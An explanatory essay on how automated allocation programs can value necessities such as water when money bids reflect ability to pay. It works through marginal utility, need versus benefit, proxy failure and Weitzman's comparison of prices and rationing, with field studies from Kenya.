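# How to value necessities in automated optimisation when money is a poor measure

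## What does it mean to put a value on a necessity?

Valuing a necessity means deciding how much one more unit of it, such as a litre of water or a dose of medicine, is worth to each person who might receive it. Hospitals, relief agencies and governments make such judgements all the time but seldom write them down as numbers, which a program that divides a scarce good needs. The easiest numbers to find are sums of money, such as prices, bids and past spending. Economists have known for more than a century that these sums reflect what people can afford as well as what the good would do for them. Much of the subject is about when that matters and what could replace money.

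Suppose a tanker brings 1,000 litres of clean water to a district whose supply has failed, and a program must divide the water among the households. To compare divisions, the program needs a number for how much each litre would help each household, such as the fifth litre for a family with an infant or the fiftieth for a couple with a full cistern. Nobody has those numbers, though the designers may have last year's water bills or could ask the households for bids.

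Water is a necessity in the sense that having too little of it causes serious harm and other goods are poor substitutes for it. Economists also call a good a necessity if its share of the household budget falls as income rises. Bread usually fits both definitions. Matches fit only the budget definition, since rich households buy hardly more of them than poor ones. If a course of dialysis were so expensive that poor households bought none of it, it would count as a luxury under the budget definition.

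### Water and diamonds

Adam Smith gave the classic statement of the difficulty in *Of the Origin and Use of Money*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He separates "value in use", the usefulness of a thing, from "value in exchange", its power to purchase other things. Price does not always follow usefulness. Nothing is more useful than water, yet it buys almost nothing, while a diamond has scarcely any use but buys a great deal.

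Several economists found the solution about a century later, at nearly the same time. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), William Stanley Jevons distinguished the total utility of a commodity from the utility of any particular portion of it, using water as an example. A quart a day saves a person from a distressing death, and several gallons more are useful for cooking and washing. Beyond that, another gallon makes no difference, and eventually more water becomes a nuisance. Jevons also asks the reader to imagine dividing a day's food into ten equal parts and taking them away one at a time. Losing the first part hardly matters, losing the second is noticeable, losing the third does harm, and each further loss is more serious until the person is close to starving. He puts no figure on the utility of the last two parts, which keep the person alive, because he considers it "infinitely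 great".

The total utility of water is enormous, but its marginal utility, the gain in well-being from one more unit, is usually tiny. Price depends on marginal utility. Where water is plentiful, people use it until the last gallon does them very little good, so they will pay very little for that gallon. Diamonds are so scarce that hardly anyone has enough of them for one more to be worth little, so their price stays high.

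The tanker's program therefore can't look up a single value for water, because the value of a litre depends on which household receives it and how much water that household already has. Ordinary prices are a poor guide even to that value. Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), describes a man who would give ten shillings for a single pound of tea in the year rather than go without. At two shillings a pound, he buys ten pounds. The price measures what the tenth pound is worth to him, and the worth of the first can't be inferred from it. A water tariff likewise reflects the value of the least important litre a household uses, perhaps one for the garden, while a program dividing an emergency supply has to value the most important litres.

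### The willingness-to-pay identity

Marshall thought that nobody could measure desires or satisfactions directly. Economists, he wrote, fall back on the price a person is willing to pay, "with all its faults". One fault arises because the law of diminishing utility applies to money too. The marginal utility of money, which is the gain in well-being from one more dollar, is usually higher for poorer people because they have more pressing things left to buy. Marshall gives the example of two clerks, one on £100 a year and the other on £300. The poorer clerk will walk to work in heavier rain than the richer one before paying for a ride. If a ride costs twopence, the richer clerk might take a hundred a year and the poorer one twenty. Each thinks his last ride is only just worth the fare, but the poorer clerk gains more from his because giving up twopence is a greater sacrifice for him.

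Willingness to pay is the most that a person would give for one more unit. Its connection with well-being fits in a line:

**willingness to pay = marginal utility of the good ÷ marginal utility of money**

Irving Fisher, in *Mathematical investigations in the theory of value and prices*, derives this from the observation that the last small amount a buyer takes has the same utility for him as the money he pays for it. So the marginal utility of the good equals the marginal utility of money times the price, an equation Fisher calls "fundamental". Dividing both sides by the marginal utility of money gives the line above, because the price of that last amount is what the buyer was willing to pay for it.

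Two equally thirsty people can make very different bids for a litre of water that would help them equally. The poorer person stops bidding sooner because he must give up part of a meal to spend a dollar, while the richer person gives up something he will not notice.

The arithmetic also shows how little one can infer about a household's need from its bid. Dividing utility per litre by utility per dollar gives dollars per litre, so the unit of utility cancels out. A bid of five dollars could come from a desperate household with little money or from a comfortable one that would find the water handy.

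Money is a much better measure when it compares goods for a single person, and this is the strongest argument for using it. Suppose a woman will pay four dollars for one more bag of rice and two dollars for one more bar of soap. Each sum is the good's worth to her divided by what a dollar is worth to her that day. The divisor is the same for both, so it cancels, and the rice is worth twice as much to her as the soap. Marshall makes the same point when he says that, at one time and with a person's resources unchanged, the prices he is just willing to pay are in the same ratio as the utilities. The comparison becomes unreliable when somebody sets her four dollars against her neighbour's, because a dollar may be worth more to one of them than to the other.

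The identity is exact only for small amounts, which matters particularly for necessities. As a family spends more of its income on water, it has less left for food and rent, so its marginal utility of money rises. The first litres may be worth everything to the family, as Jevons says, but it cannot bid more than it owns or can borrow. Bids are therefore least informative for the units that make a good a necessity.

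### Need and benefit

So far the argument has concerned benefit, which is how much better off a person becomes if given one more unit. Need is how far a person falls short of an adequate level of something. People often confuse the two in everyday talk, but in medicine it is easy to find cases where they differ. Herlitz (2016), in *Indeterminacy and the principle of need*, imagines two patients, Anna and Ben. Anna has a spinal injury that will leave her paralysed from the waist down without treatment, but with treatment she would recover completely. Ben has severe paranoid schizophrenia. He cannot work and has great trouble forming relationships, and treatment would improve his health only slightly. Ben is worse off, but Anna would gain more from treatment.

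The United Kingdom had to choose between these ideas when it redesigned how it allocates donated livers. The *national liver offering roadshow presentation* from NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the country, lists the candidate rules. A rule based on need offers the liver to the patient with the shortest predicted survival without a transplant. A rule based on "utility" (as transplant doctors, not economists, use the word) offers it to the patient with the longest predicted survival after one. A rule based on benefit offers it to the patient with the greatest difference between the two predictions.

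The sickest patient can lose out under the benefit rule because, as the British Liver Trust explains, the sickest may not live as long after a transplant as people who were healthier when they had it. *Balancing Outcome vs. Urgency in Modern Liver Transplantation* criticises "sickest first" allocation for shifting deaths from the waiting list to the months after surgery. In a simulation reported in *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, the benefit rule reduced deaths on the waiting list and yielded the most years of life across the population. This is good evidence for the rule if the goal is to maximise years of life, though the result depends on how accurate the simulation's survival predictions are. Under the scheme that began in March 2018, patients who will not live long without a transplant still come first, in order of waiting time, and the benefit score ranks only those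 on the ordinary list, according to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*.

Not everyone uses the word "need" for the shortfall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Health Care Rationing* considers defining health need as any decrement in health, which is close to the shortfall. Culyer (2001) rejects this definition in *Equity* because a patient whom no treatment can help may be very ill but has no need of treatment. Culyer defines need as the resources it would take to exhaust a person's capacity to benefit. Herlitz wants a composite of shortfall and capacity to benefit. Part of this disagreement is about the word itself, and using "need" for the shortfall and "benefit" for the gain at least makes the disagreement clear.

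Culyer's account also shows why benefit is harder to measure than shortfall. Benefit is the difference between a person's health with care and without it, not between health before and after. A patient who is weaker a year after an operation may have gained greatly from it if he would otherwise have died. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so every figure for benefit contains a prediction. A shortfall can be observed once people have settled what level counts as adequate. Culyer notes that this level also changes, since what a person needs to flourish in Britain today differs from what he needed there in the Middle Ages.

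The numerator of the identity is the marginal utility of the good, which is a benefit as the buyer sees it. If someone found a perfect correction for differences in wealth, the corrected bids would rank Anna above Ben, and anyone who thinks Ben has the stronger claim would have to base that judgement on something other than the bids.

### Objectives, proxies and shadow prices

An optimiser is a procedure that searches the available choices for the one that maximises a quantity, called its objective function. For the tanker, the choices are all the ways of splitting 1,000 litres, and the objective function gives each split a score. Anything the designers leave out of the score has no effect on the result. If the score is litres delivered per hour, the highest-scoring split sends all the water to the houses nearest the tanker, even if their cisterns are already full.

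A more sensible objective would score well-being, but somebody must then decide how to combine the well-being of many households. A social welfare function is a rule that turns the well-being of many people into one ranking of outcomes. The simplest adds everyone's well-being together, so the next litre goes where it does the most good. Another counts only the well-being of the worst-off household, so the next litre goes there even if it does only a little good. Choosing between these formulas raises the difference between Anna and Ben again.

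With addition, the mathematics is short. Write uᵢ(xᵢ) for the well-being that household i gets from xᵢ litres. The program looks for the amounts that maximise

u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ), subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = 1,000.

When marginal utility falls as a household receives more water, the best split makes the last litre do equal good in every household that receives any. If it did more good in one household than in another, moving a little water between them would raise the total. The good done by that last litre is the shadow price of the water, which is the amount by which the objective would improve if the tanker held one more litre. Nobody pays this price, but planners can use it to judge whether a second tanker is worth sending or whether a litre would do more good at the clinic. It is measured in the objective's units per litre, such as well-being per litre or dollars per litre.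 If the objective is in dollars, the shadow price has any faults that dollars have as a measure.

Designers cannot measure uᵢ directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A hospital system might use a patient's past costs as a proxy for illness. An optimiser selects extreme values of the proxy, and the error in these is often large too. This weakens the usual defence of a proxy, which is that it tracks the target on average.

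This can happen with bids for water. Suppose households differ in how much good a litre would do them and in how much a dollar matters to them. Suppose also that the two are unrelated and follow equally wide bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The correlation between bids and benefit (in logarithms) is then about 0.7, which many analysts would gladly accept. But if the program selects households that bid sixteen times the typical amount, the litre typically does them only four times the typical good. The other factor of four comes from dollars mattering less to them. At a hundred times the typical bid, each factor is ten. The harder the program selects on bids, the more it overstates the benefit. Real districts may well be worse, since poor households are often the ones short of water, and their high marginal utility of money then cancels out their high marginal utility of water in the bid.

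A proxy can also fail because the optimiser pushes it outside the range where anyone has checked it. Among households that get between five and fifty litres of water a day, those with more are probably better off, so litres delivered would look like a fair measure of well-being. But a program that maximises litres will soon reach Jevons's region of indifference and keep delivering more. People often call both kinds of failure Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

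### Why money is the usual proxy

Designers use money despite all this, for good reasons. Sales are recorded as they happen, while somebody has to go out and collect data on thirst or pain. Money is also divisible, so it can register small differences. Smith describes a man who wants salt but has only cattle to trade, so he must buy a whole ox's worth. With metal, he could pay for exactly the amount he wants. Most importantly, money makes different goods comparable. A planner who must choose between water, blankets and antibiotics has no natural common unit for them, and prices provide one.

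Sales records have gaps, though. Marshall says that a person's demand takes effect only when his offer reaches the price at which others will sell. Someone whose best offer is too low buys nothing, so the records don't distinguish him from someone who didn't want the good. Marshall also warns that price measures the desire that prompted a purchase, not the satisfaction that followed. Some desires rest on habit, and many on expectations that are never fulfilled. When buyers cannot judge a medicine's effects, the gap between desire and satisfaction may be as serious as the gap due to income.

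Fisher found that a market with uniform prices maximises total gains if one measures each person's gains in units of his own marginal utility of money. But he notes the objection that these units differ in size. A poor man's gain is counted in fewer, larger units than a rich man's, yet the sum gives every unit the same weight. Fisher reasons that to maximise utility itself, one would have to move income from rich to poor until an extra dollar gave everyone the same utility, or else charge each person a price inversely proportional to his marginal utility of money. Either would require what Fisher calls "some mysterious knowledge" of how one person's utility compares with another's, which prices do not provide.

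## Why does the same necessity differ in worth between people and moments?

A small model puts numbers on Fisher's objection to adding up different people's dollars. Suppose that everyone's well-being on a given day is

**utility = a·ln(w − s) + b·ln(c)**

Here w is the litres of water a person has that day, s is the subsistence level, and c is the dollars the person spends on everything else. The constants a and b are the weights on water and other spending. Economists call this the Stone-Geary form, after Richard Stone and Roy Geary. Because of the logarithms, each further litre or dollar adds less utility than the one before. Only water above the subsistence level enters the first logarithm, so utility falls without limit as w drops towards s.

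The marginal utility of water is a ÷ (w − s), and the marginal utility of money is b ÷ c. Dividing one by the other, as in the willingness-to-pay identity, gives

**willingness to pay per litre = a·c ÷ (b·(w − s))**

A person's bid for water therefore doubles when his other spending doubles, even if he is no thirstier. It also doubles when the amount of water he has above the subsistence level halves.

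### Wealth

For illustration, let a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and s = 15 litres. A poor man has 20 litres of water and $3 a day for everything else. A rich woman has 200 litres and $300.

| | Poor man | Rich woman |
|---|---|---|
| Water above subsistence (w − s) | 5 litres | 185 litres |
| Marginal utility of water | 0.02 | 0.00054 |
| Marginal utility of money | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Willingness to pay per litre | $0.067 | $0.18 |

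A program that sold the next litre to the highest bidder would send it to the woman, although it would add about 34 times as much utility for the man. (For a very small amount of water, the ratio is 37.) She would outbid him because a dollar is worth 100 times as much to him as to her, which more than offsets his greater gain from the water.

His bid could overtake hers if he had less water or more money. On $3 a day, he bids 18 cents only when his water falls to 16.85 litres, less than two litres above subsistence. By then the litre would do him 100 times as much good as it would do her. If he kept his 20 litres, he would need a little over $8 a day to bid that much.

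The man's low bid makes sense. If the woman offered him 12 cents a litre, he would sell her two litres and be better off by his own utility function, because 24 cents would do more for him than the water. Cash may therefore be the better gift for anyone who can hand out both. But the tanker carries only water, and the program has to send it where it does the most good.

The factor of 37 depends on assuming that both people's utilities are measured on the same scale. If the woman felt everything 37 times as intensely as the man, the litre would do equal good in both households, but her choices and bids would stay the same, because multiplying her whole utility function by 37 changes neither. Anyone who uses the model to compare people therefore has to justify the assumption separately, usually by arguing that people are similar enough for the same shortage to hurt them about equally.

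Capra and Kniesner (2025), in *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper*, conclude that the evidence does not support the falling marginal utility of income that some economists use to justify counting redistribution in benefit-cost analysis. They discuss a 2023 reanalysis by Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers of data in which 33,391 employed American adults reported by smartphone how they felt at random moments. Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income. Among the least happy fifth, happiness levelled off at high incomes, while among the happiest people it rose faster and faster.

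That conclusion seems too strong. The term b·ln(c) describes a straight line against the logarithm of income, which implies that a dollar matters less to richer people. Going from $20,000 to $40,000 adds as much happiness as going from $200,000 to $400,000, so each dollar adds ten times as much in the lower range. The reanalysis is a bigger problem for the assumption of a shared scale, because happy and unhappy people seem to have curves of different shapes. A sample of employed Americans also can't show much about people who live on $3 a day.

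### Alternatives

A household with a working well a short walk away will not pay much for a litre of water from the tanker, however thirsty it would be without either source. The litre is worth no more to the household than the trouble of fetching one from the well. A program that measures only the water in the household's cistern will overvalue deliveries and send too much.

Other goods can also take the place of water to some extent. A family with money can buy paper plates instead of washing dishes, or pay a laundry to wash its clothes. Economists measure how easily one good replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage change in the ratio of two goods a person uses when the rate at which he is willing to trade one for the other changes by one per cent and his well-being stays constant. The elasticity ranges from zero, where the goods are useful only in fixed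 proportions, like left and right shoes, to infinity, where one replaces the other at a constant rate, like two brands of the same bottled water.

In the model, it takes more money to make up for each lost litre of water as a person approaches subsistence. Suppose someone takes the poor man's water a litre at a time and pays him just enough to keep his utility unchanged. He needs about 7.5 cents for the first litre, 10 cents for the second, 15 cents for the third and 27 cents for the fourth. No sum would compensate him for the fifth, which would bring him down to 15 litres. The rich woman needs between 18 and 19 cents for each of her first five litres.

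Baumgärtner, Drupp and Quaas (2015), in *Subsistence, Substitutability and Sustainability in Consumption*, derive the elasticity for a family of utility functions that includes this one. When a and b add up to one, as they do here, their formula becomes

**elasticity of substitution = 1 − b·s ÷ w**

The elasticity is 0.93 for the woman with 200 litres and 0.325 for the man with 20. It approaches 0.1 as his supply nears 15 litres. Baumgärtner and colleagues use a different function below the subsistence level, where the logarithm is undefined. They assume that a person gives absolute priority to the necessity and will not trade any of it for other goods, which makes the elasticity zero.

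For some functions in the family, the same good can be a substitute for other goods when it is plentiful and a complement to them when it is scarce. Water is an example. When its price rises, a high-income household buys less water and more of other things. A low-income household has to keep buying most of its water, so it buys less of everything else. This result is theoretical, but it is a reason to distrust elasticities estimated from households with plenty of water. Such estimates will probably exaggerate how well a household near subsistence can cope with less water.

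The result also depends on the subsistence level, s. Baumgärtner and colleagues use "subsistence" to mean more than bare survival and allow it to include immaterial things, so s is partly a social judgement, like the adequate level in the definition of need.

Some goods are worth having only together. A drug that spoils in the heat is no use to a patient without a refrigerator. Suppose a clinic has refrigerator space for 60 vials and receives 100. The last 40 vials are worth nothing there, and one more place in the refrigerator would be worth as much as a usable vial. A program that values drugs and refrigerators separately and then adds the values will send vials to places that cannot store them. The mistake can be worse with powdered infant formula, because a parent who mixes it with dirty water may make the child ill.

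### Circumstances

A person's utility function can change with circumstances such as illness, heat or a disaster, which economists call state-dependent utility. In the model, a, b and s then take different values in different states.

Suppose a heatwave raises everyone's subsistence level from 15 to 18 litres. The poor man now has only two litres above it instead of five, so another litre does him two and a half times as much good as before. His bid rises from 6.7 cents to 16.7 cents, while the rich woman's rises only from 18.0 to 18.3 cents. She still outbids him, although the litre would now do him 91 times as much good as it would do her.

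Illness can lower a person's bid while increasing their need. Suppose the man falls ill in ordinary weather. He now needs 18 litres, and he loses so many days' wages that he has only $1 a day for other things. His bid falls to 5.6 cents, even though the litre would do him two and a half times as much good as when he was well. A program that treated his lower bid as a sign of lower need would take water away from him when he became sick.

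Illness may also change how much a person gets out of other spending. They may enjoy a good meal less, which lowers the value of a dollar to them, or they may need to pay someone to look after their children, which raises it. Whether the value rises or falls probably depends on the illness. In either case, bids that designers collected from healthy people in an ordinary month are a poor guide.

The money value of a necessity also depends on whether people are asked to buy it or give it up. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take to give up a unit. For most everyday goods, it should be close to willingness to pay. The rich woman would pay about 18 cents for one more litre and accept about 18 cents to lose one. But someone with 16 litres and $3 would pay at most 22 cents for a seventeenth litre, and no sum would persuade him to give up the sixteenth. This gap is possible because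 his income limits what he can pay but not what he can demand.

Part of this gap arises because the utility curve gets very steep near subsistence, so losing a litre lowers utility by more than gaining one raises it. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, may widen the gap further. The choice of question can therefore affect whether a company that wants to close a village's only well is able to do so. Asking what the villagers would pay to keep the well treats it as the company's, while asking what they would accept to lose it treats it as theirs. If the villagers are poor, the company may be able to outbid them under the first question but unable to compensate them under the second. Choosing between the questions requires deciding who is entitled to the well, which the utility function cannot settle.

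### Time

The model describes a single day, and adding up days can be badly misleading for a necessity. A person who gets 20 litres of water a day for five days receives 100 litres, and so does a person who gets nothing for four days and 100 litres on the fifth, but the second person may die before the water arrives. An objective function that counts litres per week would treat the two schedules as equally good.

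Many necessities have deadlines of this kind. Antivenom has to reach a patient within hours of a snakebite, and a dose that arrives the next week is worth nothing to them. Other harms are irreversible but not fatal. A child who goes hungry in the first years of life may never fully catch up in growth, even if the family later has plenty of food. Ordinary discounting, which lowers a good's worth by the same small percentage for each day of delay, describes neither case, because the worth stays high until the deadline and then drops sharply.

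The worth of a necessity also depends on how much of it a person already holds and how long that has to last. If a household of one has 100 litres in its cistern and expects a delivery in two days, it can use 50 litres a day. If the delivery will take five days, the same 100 litres allows only 20 a day. In the model, this delay makes another litre seven times as valuable. How a program should spread its own stock over successive days is a separate problem.

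Over years, the value of a scarce good changes relative to the value of other goods. If the rate at which people will trade the two depends only on the ratio in which they have them, the definition of the elasticity leads to a simple rule:

**yearly rise in relative value = (growth of other consumption − growth of the good) ÷ elasticity of substitution**

Suppose that consumption of other goods grows by 2 per cent a year while the supply of water shrinks by 1 per cent. The relative value of water then rises by 3 per cent a year if the elasticity is one, and by 6 per cent if it is one half. In the second case, a future litre should count for more than a litre today, even after discounting at 4 per cent a year. A planner who applies that discount rate but values future water at today's price will count the future litre for less.

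A subsistence need changes the rule, because what matters is how fast the supply above subsistence grows or shrinks. The poor man needs 15 litres of water to subsist, so when his supply falls by 1 per cent, from 20 to 19.8 litres, the part above subsistence falls by 4 per cent. If his other spending grows by 2 per cent a year, the value of a litre to him rises by about 6 per cent in the first year, instead of 3 per cent. The rise speeds up as he nears subsistence. If his water keeps falling by 1 per cent a year, a litre is worth about five and a half times as much to him after 20 years, compared with 1.8 times without a subsistence need. After about 29 years his supply reaches 15 litres, and no amount of other consumption can make up for a further loss.

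The original rule holds only if the ratio of the two goods determines the rate of exchange, and with a subsistence need it does not. Putting the man's elasticity of 0.325 into the rule therefore gives the wrong answer, a rise of more than 9 per cent. In this model the need speeds up the rise only when the supply of water is shrinking. If the supply stayed at 20 litres, the relative value would rise by 2 per cent a year with or without the need, though it would start higher with the need.

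Some economists respond to rising scarcity with dual discounting, using a separate discount rate for the scarce good. In *Limits to substitution between ecosystem services and manufactured goods and intergenerational decision-making*, Drupp (2014) surveys the evidence on elasticities of substitution for ecosystem services and argues that subsistence requirements ultimately limit those elasticities. Choosing the right discount rate may therefore not be enough for a planner. When Baumgärtner and colleagues apply their model to a renewable resource, they find that a subsistence requirement may leave no path that is both optimal and sustainable, where "sustainable" means that utility never declines and consumption stays above the requirement.

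### What poor households bid for clean water

The worked examples assume a figure for how much people care about water. Field studies can measure what poor households give up for it, but they cannot always show why those households give up so little.

In *Spring Cleaning* (2011), Kremer, Leino and colleagues studied rural households in western Kenya, most of which collected water from natural springs. The charity International Child Support was sealing springs in concrete so that water flowed from a pipe instead of seeping out of the ground, where dirty vessels and runoff can contaminate it. The charity could not afford to protect all the springs at once, so it protected them in random order. The researchers compared springs protected early with those protected later, using data on 184 springs and 1,354 households.

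Protection reduced contamination with *E. coli*, a bacterium that is a sign of faeces, by 66 per cent at the spring. In people's homes the reduction was only about 24 per cent, because water picks up germs again while people carry and store it. Protection still lowered the share of young children who had had diarrhoea in the past week by 4.7 percentage points, or about a quarter, from 19 per cent in the comparison group. Most of the improvement was among girls, which the researchers could not explain.

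Landowners in the area let their neighbours use springs for free, so the water had no price. But households usually had several sources to choose from, and the researchers could see how much farther people would walk to reach a protected spring. On average, a household valued a year of protection at 32.4 eight-hour working days of walking. To convert this into money, the researchers asked 104 people how many extra minutes they would walk for protected water and how much they would pay for it. Their answers implied a value of about 9 cents for a day of a water collector's time. At that rate, a year of protection was worth $2.96 to a household.

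The researchers calculated from this that households would pay at most $0.89 to prevent a case of child diarrhoea and $769 to prevent a child's death. That comes to $23.68 for each disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a measure that combines years of life lost to early death with years lived in poor health. Health planners often regard anything under $100 or $150 per DALY as good value in a poor country. A planner who accepted the households' valuations would therefore protect far fewer springs than one who used the usual figures.

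The low figure owes a lot to how time was converted to money. More than a month's work is a considerable sacrifice, but it comes to only $2.96 because the researchers valued a day at about 7 per cent of the local farm wage. They also tried 25 per cent, which gives $83.61 per DALY. The full wage would give four times that, or about $334, well above the planners' threshold. Kremer and colleagues have good reasons to think the full wage is too high, since farm work is not always available and women and children collect the water. Even so, the same behaviour looks like strong demand when measured in days but weak demand when measured in dollars, as one would expect if cash is scarcer than time.

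Asking people directly gave higher figures. When respondents ranked the sources they would prefer, the implied value of protection was $4.96 a year. When interviewers asked how much they would pay to keep their spring protected, the average was $17.64. But respondents who were first asked about 500 shillings averaged $23.91, while those first asked about 250 shillings averaged $12.62. Because the answers nearly doubled with the opening figure, they are weak evidence of what anyone would pay. The walking data have the advantage of recording what people actually did.

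### Poverty, information or preference?

Kremer and colleagues argue that their results fit a model in which demand for health rises steeply with income. They use work by Robert Hall and Charles Jones, in which the value of a year of life is roughly proportional to the square of a person's consumption. Starting from an American valuation of $3 million to $6 million per life, the model predicts $953 to $2,711 in Kenya. If people at the study site consume a fifth less than the Kenyan average, the prediction is $477 to $1,603, which includes the estimate of $769. Kenyan parents could therefore care about their children's lives as much as American parents do and still appear to value them thousands of times less in dollars. Poverty could account for the whole difference, though a range this wide would also fit other explanations.

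One possible explanation is that parents did not know how much protection helped. They mostly knew that protected springs were cleaner than other types of source, but their ratings of particular sources correlated only weakly (0.12) with measured *E. coli*. The health benefit is also hard to notice. A typical child might have four bouts of diarrhoea a year instead of five, and the family could not tell which bout the spring had prevented. However, households with an extra year's experience of protection did not value it any more, and knowing that dirty water causes diarrhoea made no significant difference. A year may be too short to learn about something so variable, so neither result rules out poor information.

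Another possibility is that households give child health a lower priority than planners do. J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarises trials of anti-poverty programmes, presents this as the alternative to ignorance in its summary of the study, and adds that anecdotal evidence suggests people do understand the link between clean water and diarrhoea. These two explanations leave out poverty. A parent can understand the link and value the child's health highly but have even more urgent uses for the money. Households with more children under three were not willing to walk farther for protected water, which might suggest indifference, but walking was also harder for them because they had small children to carry or leave behind.

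These explanations have different consequences for an optimiser. If low bids are due to poverty, a program that uses them will neglect the people the good would help most. If they are due to poor information, the bids mismeasure even what each household wants for itself. If they reflect a considered preference for spending on something else, overriding them needs a separate justification, such as that a child has little say in how the household spends its money, or that a family may ignore the infections it passes on to its neighbours. Kremer and colleagues call a planner who uses the higher health valuation "paternalistic", but only for convenience, and they leave open which planner is right.

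### A test with credit

An experiment with cookstoves in Nairobi separated some of these explanations. Cooking fuel is a necessity, though a stove is not, and households in the sample spent much of their income on energy. The stove's benefit is largely a saving in money, so one can compare it with a household's bid without comparing different people's utilities.

Berkouwer and Dean (2022), in *Credit, Attention, and Externalities in the Adoption of Energy Efficient Technologies*, enrolled 1,018 people in some of the city's poorest areas who cooked mainly on traditional charcoal stoves, and offered them an efficient stove that cost $40 in the shops. Each respondent named the highest price she would pay, then opened a sealed envelope containing a random price. If that price was no higher than her bid, she bought the stove at that price. Her best strategy was to bid honestly, because bidding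 too high risked paying more than the stove was worth to her and bidding too low risked missing a bargain.

The stove reduced spending on charcoal by 39 per cent, or $2.28 a week. At that rate it would pay for itself in about four months and save $237 over two years. Yet the average bid was only $12, even though respondents had a month's notice that they could buy a stove and so had time to save some cash. Of the 385 who did not get one, none had bought one elsewhere by the next visit about a month later, so in sales records they would have looked like people who did not want a better stove.

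Berkouwer and Dean offered a random group a three-month loan at 1.16 per cent interest a month, which raised the average bid by $12.54, to about $25. They also tested whether people were overlooking the savings. Another random group received regular text messages about their charcoal spending, worked out a year's savings on paper, and wrote down what they would do with the money. This had no effect on their bids. Even without these prompts, respondents expected on average to save $89 in the first year, not very far below the actual $119. Poor information can therefore explain little of the gap, at least for a product that people already knew from television and friends.

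The loan mainly reduced what a household had to give up on the day of the purchase. It did not improve the stove or make anyone want to cook more. In terms of the identity, the loan lowered the marginal utility of the money the household had to spend, so the bid went up. Berkouwer and Dean conclude that researchers should be cautious about measuring welfare by willingness to pay in such settings, because limited ability to pay may be holding it down.

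Easier access to cash explains only part of the increase. Some borrowers may have bid high because they did not intend to repay, though the loan still raised bids by $4.52 on the most conservative assumption about defaults. Reminding people of the future repayments reduced the loan's effect by about $4, so the loan appealed partly because future costs seemed less real. Preferences may also have contributed to the shortage of cash, since people who find it hard to save have less money available when a good investment comes along. But Berkouwer and Dean find that impatience alone cannot explain bids as low as $12.

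They also found no relationship between how much a household bid and how much it stood to save, even among those who had the loan. The stove cut charcoal use by a similar percentage for almost everyone, so households that spent more on charcoal had more to gain in dollars. Giving the stoves to the highest bidders would have been no better than a lottery at finding the households that would save the most.

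## When does a price get a necessity to those who need it most?

How well a price directs a scarce necessity to those who need it most depends on whether purchases differ mainly because needs differ or because incomes do. In some markets, prices direct goods to the right households much better than bids did for the Nairobi cookstoves. For example, people on similar incomes buy different amounts of medicine largely because some of them are ill, so a price can separate them by need without anyone having to examine them.

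### Weitzman's comparison

Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, turned this into a formula. A planner has a fixed supply of some good and cannot tell one household from another. She can hand out equal rations, or sell the good at the price that clears the market. If she sells it, each household buys

**x = A − Bλp + ε**

Here x is the quantity and p is the price. A is what the average household would take if the good were free, and B is how strongly purchases respond to the price. λ is the household's marginal utility of money, scaled so that it averages one. At a price of $3, a household with λ = 2 buys the amount the average household would buy at $6.

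The last term, ε, is how much more or less a household buys than others on the same income, and it averages zero. Weitzman calls it need, though it is closer to benefit.

If everyone had the same income, a household would buy x̄ + ε at the market-clearing price, where x̄ is the supply per head. Weitzman treats this as the household's ideal share. He measures the loss from any allocation method as the average squared gap between what households receive and their ideal shares.

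With equal rations everyone receives x̄, so each household's gap is its own ε and the loss is the variance of need, V[ε]. With a price, the market clears when the average purchase, A − Bp, equals x̄. Substituting this into the demand equation shows that a household buys x̄ + ε + Bp(1 − λ). Its purchase differs from its ideal share only by Bp(1 − λ), so the loss is B²p²V[λ]. The advantage of the price over rations is

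**δ = V[ε] − B²p²V[λ]**

A positive δ favours the price over the ration. The price misallocates the good only because a dollar matters more to some people than to others, and the ration does so only because some people need the good more.

Suppose A = 12, B = 1 and the supply is 9 units a head, so the price is $3. Half the households need two units more than average and half need two fewer, so V[ε] = 4. In a fairly equal society, half the households of each kind have λ = 0.5 and half have λ = 1.5, so V[λ] = 0.25. In an unequal society, four fifths have λ = 0.5 and the remaining fifth are very poor, with λ = 3, so V[λ] = 1.

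| Household | Ideal share | Equal ration | Price, fairly equal society | Price, unequal society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer, high need | 11 | 9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Richer, low need | 7 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Poorer, high need | 11 | 9 | 9.5 | 5 |
| Poorer, low need | 7 | 9 | 5.5 | 1 |

In the fairly equal society, the price leaves every household 1.5 units from its ideal share and the ration leaves it 2 units away. The losses are the squares of these distances, 2.25 and 4, so δ is 1.75 and the price does better. In the unequal society, the loss from the price rises to 9 while the loss from the ration stays at 4, so δ is −5 and the ration does better. The two methods tie when V[λ] is about 0.44.

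Scarcity matters as much as inequality. Because Bp equals A − x̄, the loss from the price depends on the square of the gap between what people would take if the good were free and what is available. If the supply in the fairly equal society fell from 9 units per person to 6, the price would double to $6 and the loss from the price would quadruple to 9, while the loss from rations would stay at 4. A society could therefore reasonably let the market allocate a good in ordinary years and ration it in an emergency, even if nobody's income had changed.

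Weitzman also rewrites the formula in terms that a household survey could measure:

**δ = 2V[ε] − σ²**

Here σ² is the variance of purchases across the whole population, and V[ε] is the variance among people with the same income. So the price does better if more than half of the variance in purchases is among people with the same income. This version depends on Weitzman's assumption that need and income are unrelated. Suppose instead that, in the fairly equal society, the poorer households were exactly the ones with high need. They would buy 9.5 units and the richer ones 8.5, with no variation within either group. The survey formula would give −0.25, which favours rations, although the price would still do better by 1.75.

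There are two reasons to think the model overstates how well a price allocates a necessity. It treats any difference in purchases between people on the same income as a difference in need, so a mother who buys little medicine because nobody has told her that it works appears to need little. Its squared loss also treats six units too few as no worse than six too many. In the unequal society, the poor household with high need gets 5 units when it should have 11, and if a household needs 6 units to stay healthy, the model greatly understates the harm.

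### Equal shares in particular goods

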